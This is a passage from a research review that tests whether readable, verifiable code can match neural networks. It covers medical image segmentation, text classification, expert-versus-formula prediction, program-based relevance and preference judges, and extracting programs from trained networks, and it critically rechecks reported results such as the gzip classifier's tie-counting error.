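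| Masses in the heart, ultrasound | 0.483 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| Heart, ultrasound (CAMUS) | 0.876 | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Caesarean scar defects, ultrasound | 0.658 | 0.718 | 0.740 |
| **Average, flat images** | **0.494** | **0.602** | **0.605** |
| Brain tumours before surgery, 3D MRI | 0.744 | 0.684 | 0.860 |
| Brain tumours after surgery, 3D MRI | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.623 |
| Brain tumours, 3D MRI (MSD) | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.786 |
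| Tumours, 3D CT | 0.722 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| **Average, 3D images** | **0.685** | **0.664** | **0.779** |

Classical code reached 82% of nnU-Net's average on flat images and 88% on 3D ones, but results varied widely between tasks. It beat nnU-Net at outlining the fetal heart and reached about 95% of its score on the CAMUS heart images, but only 60% for masses in the heart. On the CARDIAG X-rays, code got 93% of nnU-Net's score for finding the arteries, but 67% for dividing them into the right segments. Arteries full of contrast dye are dark, thin and tubular wherever they appear, so simple filters can pick them out. Telling one segment from the next depends on the whole branching pattern, which varies between patients and with the camera angle. This explanation is a guess from the scores, but it fits most of the table.

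When the agents could also train networks, their scores on 2D images rose by 0.113 on average and improved in all 22 matched comparisons. On 3D images, classical code scored higher on average, but mainly because the agents' hardware was slow. Training nnU-Net on these tasks took a median of 27 hours on a graphics processor, far more computing than the agents had.

In a further experiment, the agents revised individual outlines. When Cao and colleagues told them the true Dice score after every attempt, the average over 14 combinations of program and task rose from 0.659 to 0.790, above nnU-Net's 0.765 on the same images. Ten of the 14 programs were classical. This doesn't show that a classical program can beat nnU-Net, because the agents were editing individual outlines using a score that can only be calculated from the correct outline.

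Without the true score, the agents could judge their changes only by looking at their own results. They rated 91% of their changes as improvements, but only 50% were. They also trained their own programs to estimate the score, but these closed none of the gap in the median case. A programmer fixing ordinary software can run a test to see whether a change helped. The agents had no such test for a new patient's scan, for the same reason that nobody can write a formal specification of a tumour or a dog.

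### Photographs

Photographs of everyday objects vary much more than scans of a known organ, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test of pure code on them. The nearest attempt accompanied a 2024 online proposal to build AI out of readable code. Its two proponents tried to recognise one ImageNet class, a flower, by breaking it into parts. Petals and a central disk make up a flower head, and flower heads and other parts make up the flower. On photographs of which half showed the flower, this program was right 76% of the time and a single small network 92%.

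Only the scheme of parts was explicit in this experiment. Every part detector was a small trained network, and a large network had already divided the photographs into regions. The experiment therefore did not test hand-coded vision, though people sometimes describe it that way. The 16-point loss came from forcing small networks to follow a scheme that people can read, in a quick prototype that nobody had refined much. Replacing the part detectors with code would probably increase the loss.

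A coding agent can do more when a neural network processes the images first. Islam (2026), in *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding*, gave an agent an object detector with fixed weights and five labelled photographs of each new class, such as different species of gull and tern. The agent wrote programs that calculate how the detector should score the new classes. Across four sets of similar-looking classes, these programs averaged an F1 of 41.6, compared with 35.2 for ordinary retraining of the detector's last stages. A two-line formula that Islam distilled from the agent's programs scored 47.2. But all of these methods take as input the 1,024 numbers that the network computes for each object it detects, and nobody knows what most of those numbers mean. A standard classifier, applied to features from an earlier stage of the network, reached 71.2.

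### Are hundreds of features easier to verify than a small network?

LeaPR's best digit reader scored 96.9%, about the same as the trained network of 26,000 weights in Goworek and colleagues' test, so it is fair to compare their sizes. LeaPR's digit reader consists of up to 1,000 Python functions and 500 trees. The trees are deep and were trained on 60,000 images, so each probably has thousands of leaves, which would give the forest more than a million thresholds. For chess, LeaPR's functions alone run to as many as 50,000 lines.

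Checking whether a single tree is robust to small changes in the image is easy if we know how far each feature can move. Each leaf covers a fixed range of every feature, so a verifier can check each leaf once to find which ones the changed image could reach. With 500 trees voting, it must also consider which combinations of leaves are possible. That problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The same is true of networks built from the usual simple units, and engineers already have specialised tools for proving robustness in networks far larger than this one.

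The verifier must also work out how much each feature can change when the pixels change, which requires a separate argument for every function. For the endpoint counter, changing one pixel affects only that pixel and its eight neighbours, so the count can change by at most nine. That limit is too loose to be useful, because a 5 usually has about two endpoints and an 8 has none. A tighter limit would not help much, because two stray ink pixels side by side add two endpoints, which gives an 8 the endpoint count typical of a 5. This weakness is obvious from the function's definition, whereas the equivalent weakness in a network might take a long search to find, but seeing the weakness doesn't make robustness provable.

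One advantage of the forest is that its trees only compare numbers with thresholds, so they largely avoid the rounding errors that can invalidate proofs about networks, although the features may still contain such errors. A verifier could also check the functions one at a time for simple faults. Poesia and Sampaio discarded any function that crashed, ran too long or returned an invalid number on a sample of 10,000 training examples. A proof could rule out these faults for every possible input, and most of the functions are short enough to make that realistic. This would show that the program always returns an answer, which the small network also does.

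The program that stores every training image is much easier to verify than either, despite its 47 MB table. Let *d*₁ be the distance from a new image to the closest stored image, and *d*₂ the distance to the closest one with a different label. If the new image changes by less than (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/2, its distance to the closest stored image stays below (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2 and its distance to any image with a different label stays above it, so the label cannot change. This short proof covers every image. But the method works only because MNIST digits are centred, similar in size and drawn on a blank background. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it labels only about 40% correctly, while the best networks exceed 99%.

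## Experiments on language and judgment: where simple rules hold up and where they fail

Text is an easier starting point for code than photographs, because it arrives as words whose meanings people have already settled, while a photograph arrives as millions of brightness values. How much this helps depends on the task. To label a message as spam, a program only has to choose from a short list, and a few telltale words are often enough to decide. Summarising a contract or holding a conversation has no such list of answers. Judgments, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, often have one, but the evidence can range from three numbers to an hour of talk.

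### Programs that label text

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The ALCHEmist*, describe a system they first presented in 2024. They asked GPT-3.5 to write ten short Python programs to label the texts in a dataset, instead of having it label every text itself. The programs mostly looked for keywords and patterns, and could leave a text unlabelled. A statistical method then estimated each program's reliability from how often it agreed with the others, and combined their votes into one label per text. Finally, a small neural network learned from these labels. The table compares its scores with those of the same network trained on GPT-3.5's own labels. The scores are accuracy, except for text messages, where they are F1.

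| Task | GPT-3.5 labels each text | Programs label the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Spam in YouTube comments | 0.871 | 0.891 |
| Spam in text messages | 0.907 | 0.900 |
| Restaurant reviews, good or bad | 0.845 | 0.575 |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Medical abstracts, five topics | 0.311 | 0.346 |
| Cancer papers, three topics | 0.716 | 0.968 |
| Financial news, three moods | 0.641 | 0.660 |
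| French book reviews, three moods | 0.611 | 0.690 |

The programs did better on five of the eight datasets. They cost about 4 cents in total, while labelling the texts one by one cost about $26.

Huang, Cao and colleagues report an average improvement in accuracy of 12.9%, but that average covers only the five datasets that improved. Over all eight, the average is 2.7%, and most of that comes from the cancer papers. The French result may not be a real gain. In a later test, the network's score stayed at 0.690 while the accuracy of the programs' votes varied between 0.519 and 0.555, which suggests that the network gave every review the same label. Similarly, the programs scored 0.827 in a trial on heartbeat recordings, but about 83% of the heartbeats in that test set are normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would do as well.

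The scores in the table also come from a neural network, but the proposal depends on the code itself doing well. The votes of GPT-3.5's programs were right on 92% of the YouTube comments but only 71% of the cancer papers, where the network scored 97%.

Keyword programs work well for classifying topics and spam because each label is closely associated with particular words. A paper about thyroid cancer almost always contains "thyroid", and GPT-3.5 can make this association without seeing any of the papers. Reviews are harder to classify, probably because the effect of a word depends on its neighbours. For example, "Not nearly as good as last time" is negative even though it contains "good".

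The programs are more accurate when a stronger model writes them. The votes of GPT-4's programs were right on 82% of the restaurant reviews, compared with 65% for GPT-3.5's, and on 77% of the film reviews, compared with 71%. AI also needed fewer rules than people did for the text messages. Human experts had written 73 rules, which covered only 41% of the messages, while ten AI-written programs covered all of them and led to about the same score.

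*From Embeddings to Equations* (Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues, 2025) uses explicit formulas to classify sentences from film reviews, with an F1 of about 0.95. But the inputs to those formulas are 768 numbers that a neural network computes from each sentence. Those numbers already contain any information the network extracted about negation or irony, so the formulas replace only the last and easiest step.

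### The gzip episode

In 2023, a program of about fifteen lines became briefly famous for seeming to beat a neural network at classifying text. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, built it around gzip, a standard tool that shrinks files by replacing repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrences. Two texts on the same subject tend to share phrases, so they take up less space when gzip compresses them together. If C(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined end to end, the distance between them is

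(C(*xy*) − min(C(*x*), C(*y*))) / max(C(*x*), C(*y*)).

The gzip-based distance is a practical approximation of one based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. To label a new text, the program measures its distance from every labelled example and takes the most common label among the closest *k*. On a set of news articles, Jiang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.937, against 0.944 for BERT, a network from 2018 with 109 million parameters. They also reported that gzip beat BERT on all five datasets that were unlike BERT's training text, four of them in languages such as Swahili and Kinyarwanda.

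The mistake was in how they counted ties. They had set *k* to 2, so the vote was tied whenever the two closest examples had different labels. Their code counted a tie as correct if either label was right, which a program in use could not do without already knowing the answer. Sinai (2023), who rebuilt the method independently, credits Ken Schutte with raising the problem.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the scores as if the program had broken ties at random. On posts from 20 online discussion groups, accuracy fell from 0.685 to 0.563. Random choice gets half of the ties that include the right label, so such ties must have made up about 24% of the posts. Over seven datasets, gzip's average fell from 0.820 to 0.730, well below BERT's 0.881. It now scored below BERT on the Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili news. In the Filipino dataset, the test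 texts appeared to be the same as the training texts, so that result was meaningless.

In a later post on the site bazingagin, the first author called the method "overhyped". The author said that the paper's appendix had explained the treatment of ties, but conceded that comparing gzip's best case with other methods' ordinary scores was unfair. With random tie-breaking and all the training data, gzip still came first on one of the five datasets, Chinese news written in Roman letters.

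Opitz also tested an even older method, which counts the words in a text, multiplies each count by a learned weight for each label, and picks the label with the highest total. It averaged 0.878, so a simple program nearly matched BERT on these tasks.

Some properties of the word-counting program are also easy to prove. If the winning label leads every other label by at least *D* points, and adding any single word changes that lead by at most *w*, then adding fewer than *D*/*w* words cannot change the label. This bound takes two lines to prove and holds for every text, although Opitz's best version also rescales the counts, which would complicate it. Like a robustness guarantee for an image classifier, the bound is only a partial property, because it doesn't show that the label is correct.

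Sentiment was again the exception. Half of the Twitter posts were positive, so guessing would score 0.5. The word-counting program reached only 0.692 with the most training data Opitz tried, and gzip reached 0.559 at best. The other danger is that a program may match a network by exploiting a quirk of the dataset, as Poesia and Sampaio's detector of AI-written text did with quotation marks.

### Open-ended language

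A language model gives a probability for every possible next word. Before neural networks, the standard method was to count word sequences in a large collection of text. To estimate how likely a word is after the previous four, a count-based model divides the number of times the five-word sequence occurs by the number of times the first four words occur in sequence. Longer contexts predict better, but most never occur in the collection, so practical versions fall back on shorter ones.

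Researchers compare such models by perplexity. A perplexity of 30 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 30 equally likely words. On a standard test based on about a billion words of news, a good five-word counting model had a perplexity of 67.6 in 2013, and a neural network had reached 30.0 by 2016.

The most ambitious recent attempt at counting is Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues published in 2024. It covers 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the longest preceding context that occurs anywhere in them. Its top prediction was right 47% of the time. That is high for a lookup in a sorted index, which anyone could verify in the same way as the table of founding years. But Liu and colleagues offered it as a supplement to neural networks, whose perplexity fell when they combined the two. An index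 can only continue a text in ways that other texts have continued, so it provides no basis for answering a new question about a new document.

Rule-based programs did best in very small, simplified worlds. Around 1970, Terry Winograd wrote one that could follow typed instructions about toy blocks on a simulated table and answer questions about what it had done. It worked because every object and action in that world had a formal description, but nobody managed to extend it to ordinary conversation.

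In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time, then said which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a character, and a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s 23% of the time. But they chose GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, only 21% of the time, so the test measures how human a program seems rather than how much it can do.

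No rule-based or count-based program seems to come close to current language models at open-ended tasks, and few researchers still measure the gap. This fits the very small exponents that Michaud and colleagues found for language. Coding agents could write far more rules than the people who built the old programs. But the restaurant reviews suggest that such rules interact heavily even in a task with two possible answers, and these interactions make a long program hard to verify.

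### Experts against formulas

Simple formulas have their best record in judgment, the ability that people are most reluctant to leave to a formula. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

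William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts were clearly better in 6 to 16%. The experts' level of experience made no consistent difference. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had access to interviews with the patient or candidate.

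Simple formulas can predict better than people without carefully chosen weights. In a 1979 paper, Robyn Dawes described a study in which judges predicted the grades of psychology graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and earlier grades. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. A formula that weighted all ten measures equally reached 0.60, and one with weights fitted to other students' results reached 0.57.

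Equal weights do well because the inputs usually overlap. Take two measures with the same spread and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and suppose that the best formula gives one of them twice the weight of the other. The correlation between the best formula and the plain sum is then

4.5 / √(3 × 7) ≈ 0.98,

so the plain sum keeps 98% of the best formula's correlation with the outcome. Errors in the weights matter much less than leaving out an important measure or including a misleading one.

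### Three rules for predicting arrest

Courts in parts of the United States use COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, to help decide whom to release. Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues looked for rules that could do the same job, using records of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their program predicts an arrest within two years if any of the following is true:

- the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20
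- the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the defendant has more than three prior offences

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. It is right about two-thirds of the time, as is COMPAS. The search that produced the rules also proved that no other list built from the same conditions would do better on the training data, after a penalty for length. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid got similar accuracy from a formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions. It was right for 67% of defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

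A program this short can be checked completely. For example, it is easy to prove that an extra prior offence never changes the prediction from arrest to no arrest. But growing older can change it from no arrest to arrest, as happens when a woman with two prior offences turns 21. A verifier would find this oddity at once, and a court could then decide whether to accept it. Nobody outside the company can check COMPAS for such oddities, but that is because its workings are secret, and it is not known to be a neural network.

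### Why simple formulas do well

These predictions have few useful inputs, and much of the outcome depends on events the inputs don't cover. About 45% of the Florida defendants were arrested again, so always predicting "no arrest" would be right 55% of the time. If the best possible predictor were right 70% of the time, a formula that was right 67% of the time would be only three percentage points worse.

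More data doesn't necessarily raise that ceiling. In a contest reported by Matthew Salganik and colleagues in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how children would be doing at age 15 from nearly 13,000 facts about their families. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in some outcomes and far less in others, and were only slightly better than a formula with four inputs. Language models have no special advantage here either. In a 2025 comparison by Katherine Brown, Bradley Malin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted patients' outcomes from hospital records less well than ordinary statistical models trained on those records. Both are old models, but better reasoning can't supply information that the records lack.

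The formulas also benefit from work that people have already done. In a study that Dawes cites, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. They rated nine features of each sample and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, whereas a formula that combined the nine features did predict it. The formula combined the evidence better than the doctors did, but it needed a person or a network to turn each tissue sample into nine numbers first.

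The track record of formulas against experts therefore answers only part of the competitiveness objection. Verified code can probably take over the last step of many judgments, weighing a handful of facts, but it can take over the whole judgment only where those facts are already recorded in a form.

### When the evidence is a document

Two studies from 2026 test code on judgments that require reading. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write three programs for each search query, each about 70 lines long, to grade how relevant a document is to that query. For most collections, each program runs four yes-or-no checks on a document, such as whether it is on the subject and whether it contains an exact answer. A fixed formula turns the results into a grade from 0 to 3, and the final grade is the average of the three programs' grades,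 rounded down.

The table shows how well the grades agreed with those of trained human assessors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The comparison is with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the documents itself. In the last two columns, both methods also had 16 human grades for each query.

| Collection | Programs | Sonnet 5.5 | Programs, 16 grades | Sonnet 5.5, 16 grades |
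|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, 2019 | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
| Web passages, 2020 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.649 | 0.531 |
| Web passages, 2021 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| Web passages, 2022 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| Web passages, 2023 | 0.490 | 0.538 | 0.607 | 0.604 |
| News articles | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Covid research papers | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 |

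On short passages, the programs did about as well as the language model, and usually better with human examples. On longer documents with more detailed requirements, they did worse. The results with examples are probably optimistic, because Agichtein and colleagues chose examples of every grade, which an assessor could do only after grading the documents. When they instead used the three passages that an ordinary keyword search ranked highest, agreement hardly changed.

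The programs' typical error was to miss a paraphrase. One query asked what cold bridging is (heat escaping through a gap in a wall's insulation). A relevant passage explained this by comparing the uninsulated parts of a wall to a bridge, without using the term. All three programs searched for phrases such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge", so they gave the passage a 0, while Sonnet gave it the same grade as the human assessor. Literal matching occasionally helped, as when a query asked for the name of a baby nurse and Sonnet, unlike the programs, wrongly gave credit to a passage about a first name that means "baby's nurse".

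Agichtein and colleagues also tried four ways of correcting the programs from their known errors, and none improved agreement on new passages. A single program for all queries did far worse than programs written for each one. This is a serious limit for anyone who wants to deploy only verified code, because every new query still requires the network to write a new program. The network supplies the knowledge each program needs, such as that hydroxychloroquine is also called Plaquenil or that Monterey is in California. Each program would also need its own specification, and the only specification of "relevant" is the assessors' written guidelines.

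*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) tested code on the more open-ended task of predicting which of two answers to a question a judge would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs that score an answer on qualities such as logical coherence. Fewer than twenty of these, selected using 500 examples, voted on each pair of answers. Over five datasets, they picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time, about as often as a language model with 13 billion parameters, and ran 47 times as fast. GPT-5 was right 85.7% of the time, so the programs made about 50% more errors. In at least two of the datasets, the reference preferences came from GPT-4, so part of the score measures agreement with another network. In an earlier version, *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), at least one of the programs itself used a network to compare meanings.

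The programs in this study had a partial property that the language models lacked. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the language models' verdicts in 40 to 94% of cases, but never changed the programs' verdict. One can prove that the order never affects a program's vote, because the program scores each answer separately and compares the difference with a threshold that is the same in both directions. Swapping the answers only reverses the sign of the difference. The proof doesn't depend on how the program computes a score, so it would also work for a neural network that scored one answer at a time and always gave the same answer the same score.

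The programs were much easier to fool in other ways. Adding headings, emojis and other decoration to one of two equally good answers changed their verdict in 23% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the nine language models compared. When a coding agent removed the code's bonuses for lists and headings, the rate fell to 14%, but the decorated answer won 53% of the time, up from 49%.

Accuracy improved when the programs passed their lowest-confidence cases to a language model. With one small model as the backup, accuracy rose to 82.2%, and the combination ran about twice as fast as using that model for every case. For most of the small models, results were best when the programs passed on 32 to 42% of the cases.

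## Recovering programs from trained networks: how much comes out as code

Language models directly wrote most of the programs in the last three sections. Tegmark and Omohundro's other route is to start with a network that already does the task and work out what its weights compute. If this worked for large networks, nobody would have to rediscover the rules of vision or language that the networks had already learned. So far, researchers seem to have recovered complete programs only from very small networks trained on tasks with known short algorithms.

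### From weights to Python in four steps

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for recurrent networks. Such a network reads a list one item at a time and carries a group of numbers, its hidden state *h*, from each step to the next:

*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is the current input, *y*ᵢ is the output, and *f* and *g* are small networks. The first step is to train networks of different sizes on examples and look for the smallest one that makes no mistakes on a test of 65,536 cases.

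The second step simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights compute the same thing, because the network can store its hidden state in any coordinates as long as *f* and *g* use them consistently. The method chooses coordinates in which the hidden numbers affect one another as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this step, the code for a network that adds up the last five inputs has rules such as "next *a* = −*b* + *c* + 190". With it, the code stores the last five inputs in five variables and outputs their sum.

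The third step converts the network into a finite-state machine, which is a list of states with a rule for moving between them. For a network that adds binary numbers, the 10,000 recorded hidden states fall into four tight clusters, which represent two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. Hidden states that represent whole numbers form a regular grid instead. For example, the gaps between 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so these states are 1.5*k* + 0.2, with *k* equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. A table can then list the next state and the output for every combination of state and input.

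The last step searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. If *b* is the carry and *c* and *d* are the next two digits to add, the formulas are

digit = *b* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *d*, next carry = 1 if *b* + *c* + *d* > 1, otherwise 0,

where ⊕ gives 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. This is the carrying method taught in schools, and the network learned it from examples alone. It is also the addition program from Tegmark's 2023 talk, whose Dafny proof still took manual work.

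Michaud and colleagues tried their extraction method on 62 tasks and recovered a perfect program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, given two lists of ten numbers for each task and three attempts, solved 30. The extraction method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

Each of the 62 tasks had a short known algorithm. Michaud and colleagues wrote the list by hand and dropped any task that their networks could not learn perfectly. The method therefore failed on 30 tasks for which both a perfect network and a short program existed. It recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7. Sometimes the hidden states were too blurred, which put a few wrong entries in the table. Other networks tracked continuous quantities, which the method could not handle. A failed extraction is thus weak evidence that a task has no compact algorithm, as is a failed search by a coding agent.

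### Small transformers

Current language models are transformers, which process many words in parallel and have no single hidden state to turn into a table. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with a transformer whose parts have to settle on discrete choices during training. The programs extracted from it were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for the 2024 method. *Weights to Code* also recovered formulas for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. Its program for binary addition was right 99% of the time, which would be a good score for many networks but means that nobody can prove the program adds correctly.

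Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, first rewrote small, ordinary transformers as equivalent programs, with separate variables for each path that information can take through the layers. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, this program had 16,201,616 lines. After they removed whatever had little effect on the answers, three lines remained, which count the letters and favour the one with the highest count. They treated an extraction as successful if the program gave the network's answer on at least 90% of inputs, a much looser standard than a proof would need.

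Recovering a program depended on whether the network had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They recovered programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network handled the longer inputs, and for none of the three on which no network did. On formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, they recovered programs for 9 of the 14 networks that handled the longer inputs and none of the three that did not.

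This suggests that extraction works mainly where training has already found a compact algorithm. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied, but they expect that some of its parts might.

### Programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) looked for such parts in real language models. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between words. For each word, a head assigns weights, which add up to 1, to the words it can draw on, then combines information from those words in proportion to the weights. The result is *AV*, where *A* is the table of weights and *V* holds the values, the information the head computes from each word.

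Hayes and colleagues looked for Python functions that take a sentence and return *A*. They recorded each head's attention weights on simple children's stories and gave a summary of the patterns to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. The model wrote a function, received examples where it fitted best and worst, and revised it once. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, for about $150. Many of the programs put most of the weight on the first word, while others follow position or grammar. The programs could also call spaCy, a language toolkit whose standard English parsers are trained networks, so some of them may still depend on neural networks.

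Hayes and colleagues measure the overlap between a program's weights *Â* and a head's real weights *A* by dividing the sum of min(*A*, *Â*) over all pairs of words by the sum of max(*A*, *Â*). They then give each head the best-fitting program from all those written for the same model. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), and 79% for Llama-3B (about 3 billion). Since each word's weights add up to 1, an overlap of 79% means about 88% of the weight is in the right place. BERT, which reads text in both directions, was much harder to fit.

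A better test is to run the model with programs in place of some of its heads. Hayes and colleagues did this, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, average perplexity rose by as little as 16%. Scores on six sets of multiple-choice questions held up until they had replaced 30 to 40% of the heads. But they measured perplexity on the same stories they had used to write the programs, so it may rise more on other text.

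### What stayed in the network

The programs replaced only the table of weights, *A*. The network still computed the values and ran the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and, researchers think, store much of a model's factual knowledge.

The replaced part of GPT-2 is small, roughly 3% of the model's parameters. GPT-2 has 144 heads and about 124 million parameters. Each head computes its attention weights with two 768-by-64 matrices, which together contain about 98,000 parameters, so the matrices for a quarter of the heads contain about 3.5 million. Replacing these matrices in every head would still leave 89% of the model's parameters in place. If Tegmark is right that most parameters hold facts, this experiment left nearly all of those facts in the network, so it didn't test whether they could be moved into a database.

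Some of the replaced heads also contributed very little. As a control, Hayes and colleagues deleted heads in the same order instead of replacing them with programs. In TinyLlama, perplexity was about the same either way until roughly a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On the multiple-choice questions, the two methods gave nearly the same scores until about a third of TinyLlama's heads and half of GPT-2's had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the first heads they replaced were largely attention sinks, which put most of their weight on one uninformative word and have almost no effect on the output. A program can imitate such a head very closely, but deleting the head works about as well.

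The programs captured some of what the heads do. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, this was true once more than about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. Programs with the wrong kind of pattern raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads. But deletion is the fairer comparison, because a wrong pattern adds misleading information where an idle head would have added almost none.

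Many attention patterns hardly need a program. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) replaced a quarter of the heads with fixed patterns that depend only on word positions, doing so halfway through training so the rest of the network could adapt. Perplexity was only 0.77% higher in a model with 124 million parameters and 0.51% higher in one with a billion. Such simple patterns would be easier to verify, but they also mean that much of what the model has learned must be stored elsewhere.

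### Beyond attention

One study replaced more than attention, though only on narrow tasks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a network represents a sentence as a set of words in grammatical roles. In "cats chase dogs", for example, "cats" fills the role of subject. Their formula for the internal representation is

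*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*,

where *f*ᵢ is a list of numbers for the i-th word, *r*ᵢ is another list for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. *W* and *b* convert the sum into the network's own coordinates. They fitted all these numbers to the network's representations, then put the formula's results into the network in place of the originals.

The network's behaviour changed little, both for small networks that manipulate lists and for large language models on tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The researchers could also edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model treated the lawyer as the clever one. This is good evidence that networks can be more orderly inside than they appear from their weights. But the rest of the network still had to turn each representation into an answer, and the tasks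 came from fields that people already describe with symbols.

Another approach is to have a frontier model read the weights directly. The MIT researchers who had GPT-6 Astra write small networks also reported that it could read a network and name the game that network had been trained to play. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that the prompt told the model what each input channel meant, and that the first layer's weights matched positions on the game grid. The model may therefore have recognised a pattern in the inputs without understanding the rest of the network. Naming a network's task is also far easier than writing a program that performs the task as well as the network does.

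### Does the extractable share grow with intelligence?

In the attention study, overlap rose from 69% to 79% as the models got larger, which seems to support Tegmark's conjecture that the extractable share grows. But the three models came from different developers and differed in more than size. Hayes and colleagues' appendix also gives lower means for the two smaller models, 61% and 67%, and describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate, which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 79%.

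Overlap also depends on which programs each head can use. When each head kept the program written for it, overlap was 46% for GPT-2 and 28% for TinyLlama. TinyLlama, the larger model, had higher overlap only when each head could use any program written for its model, which gave TinyLlama 704 programs to choose from and GPT-2 144. The number of programs can't explain the further rise for Llama-3B, which had 672, but many of Llama-3B's heads attend mainly to the first word, which a very short program can imitate.

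Tegmark's conjecture also depends on how intelligent the system writing the code is. The study doesn't vary this, since largely the same models wrote the programs for every network.

There is better evidence that a more capable AI writes better code, as the comparison of coding agents on fluid flow showed. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), three Claude models wrote the weights of small transformers without training. All three reached about 100% accuracy on 13 algorithmic tasks, but the median size of their smallest perfect networks was 166 parameters for Opus 5.5, 41,600 for Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Haiku 5.5.

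On language tasks, even Opus 5.5 produced crude rules. Its best program for judging whether a film review was positive used 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule that reverses positive words after a negation. Its program for recognising paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer. Greater ability thus helped most on tasks with a known algorithm. The agents also wrote these programs from their own knowledge rather than extracting them from a trained network.

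Larger networks also have more skills to extract. If one network has ten times as many skills as another, and the extractable share rises from 69% to 79%, the number of skills that can't be extracted still grows nearly sevenfold. Tegmark's conjecture could therefore be true even as the gap between the code and the best network widens.

How much that gap matters depends on which skills are missing. Under the power-law account of skills, with the exponent of 0.083 measured for language models, code that recovered the most useful half of a network's skills would have about 6% more avoidable error than the network, and code that recovered only the most useful tenth would have about 21% more. These figures are encouraging for the proposal, but they assume that the skills can be extracted separately and still work without the rest of the network, which no experiment on a language model has shown.

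Testing the conjecture would require networks that differ only in size, and extracted code that runs without any part of the original network. For each piece of code, researchers would find the size of the ordinary network that performs equally well and divide it by the size of the original. Suppose the code from a network with 1 billion parameters performs as well as a network with 100 million, a ratio of 0.1. If the code from a network with 10 billion parameters performs as well as one with 5 billion, the ratio has risen to 0.5, as Tegmark would predict. If it still performs only as well as one with 100 million, the ratio has fallen to 0.01, and nobody can extract what the larger network has added. Repeating the test with weaker and stronger AIs doing the extraction would show how much the results depend on their ability rather than on the size of the network.

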